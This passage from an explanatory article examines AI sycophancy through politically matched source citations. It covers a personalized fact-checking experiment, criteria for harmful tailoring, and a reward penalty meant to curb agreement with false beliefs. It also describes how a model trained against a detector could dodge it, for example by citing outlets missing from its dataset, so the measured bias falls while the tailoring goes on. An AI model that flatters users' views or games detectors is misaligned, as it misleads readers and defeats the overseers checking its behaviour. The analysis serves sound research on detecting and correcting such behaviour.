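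The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true. The bot then drew on articles from news sources that a separate model predicted the participant would prefer, and wrote in a style predicted to suit that participant. On a five-point scale, participants who read the bot's response moved 0.35 points toward the truth on average, compared with 0.10 points in the control group. One table in the paper reverses these figures, but the text and the other results indicate that the bot's readers moved further.

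The experiment had no bot that gave accurate information without personalizing it, so the congenial sources may have contributed nothing. Any well-informed response might have helped more than a third participant's opinion did. Proma and colleagues also found stronger shifts when the bot's responses mixed cues of different source leanings, so people may not need sources only from their own side. Unlike the experiment's bot, a deployed model isn't given the right answer first, and the researchers warn that a similar bot without such safeguards could spread misinformation.

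The objection still shows that an evaluation needs to distinguish harmless from harmful tailoring. A reasonable criterion is whether swapping the source changes the claim, the confidence with which the model states it, or the quality of the evidence. If the owner and the organiser read the same sentence with the same caveats, and each magazine reports the same study equally well, the swap does little harm. If "may cost some jobs" becomes "will cost jobs", or a magazine column replaces a review of the research, the swap counts as harmful.

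Any measure of evidence quality has to include how well the cited evidence represents the rest of the evidence, because an answer can be lopsided even if every citation is sound. This criterion is also worth applying to a long series of answers, because a reader who sees only her own side's outlets may never learn that the other side's outlets report the same facts, even if no single citation misleads her.

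### Penalizing the pattern during training

A developer who finds harmful matching could try to train it away. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

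Here *A* is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The term *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of *e*<sup>βr</sup> over the base model's agreeing answers, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average over its non-agreeing answers. The paper's Theorem 6 proves that, of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, this penalty produces the one closest to the model ordinary training would have given.

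The same math applies if *A* instead marks answers that cite a congenial source. In the author-coupled minimum-wage example, the penalty on prompts with a right-leaning cue is 0.241, equal to the reward gap, and the share of answers quoting *National Review* returns to 50%.

The penalty works less well when the choice of sources follows from the answer's stance. In the earlier example where agreement added 0.5 points to the reward, training with a β of 5 raised the share of congenial citations from 55% to 76%. A penalty of about 0.19 on those citations would bring their share back to 55%, but it would only reduce the share of answers that agree with the user from 92% to 88%.

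The theorem also guarantees only that training won't make the behaviour more common. If the base model had already learned from its training text to match sources to users, the penalty would not remove that tendency. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their correction, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, Shapira and colleagues suggest a single one for all the relevant prompts, which would limit agreement only on average.

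The test depends on a detector that can recognise the behaviour. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model acting as judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. They warn that stance is often implicit, that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that training a model against the detector may teach it to exploit those mistakes. A detector for congenial sources would have to infer the user's politics, identify each outlet's leaning, and allow for cases where the congenial source is the best one.

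If the detector looks up outlets in DomainDemo, the model could avoid the penalty by citing a partisan newsletter missing from the dataset, or by naming a columnist without the magazine. The measured source gap would fall to zero, while the owner and the organiser still got sources from their own sides.

After a developer trains a model against a detector, a good result on that detector may mean only that the model has learned to avoid detection. The final test therefore needs outlets, questions and scores that were not used in training. Switching from audience scores to editorial ratings would help, but the two largely match, and both may miss the same small outlets. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers should also review a sample of citations, since they can judge whether a source missing from both lists seems to belong to their side.
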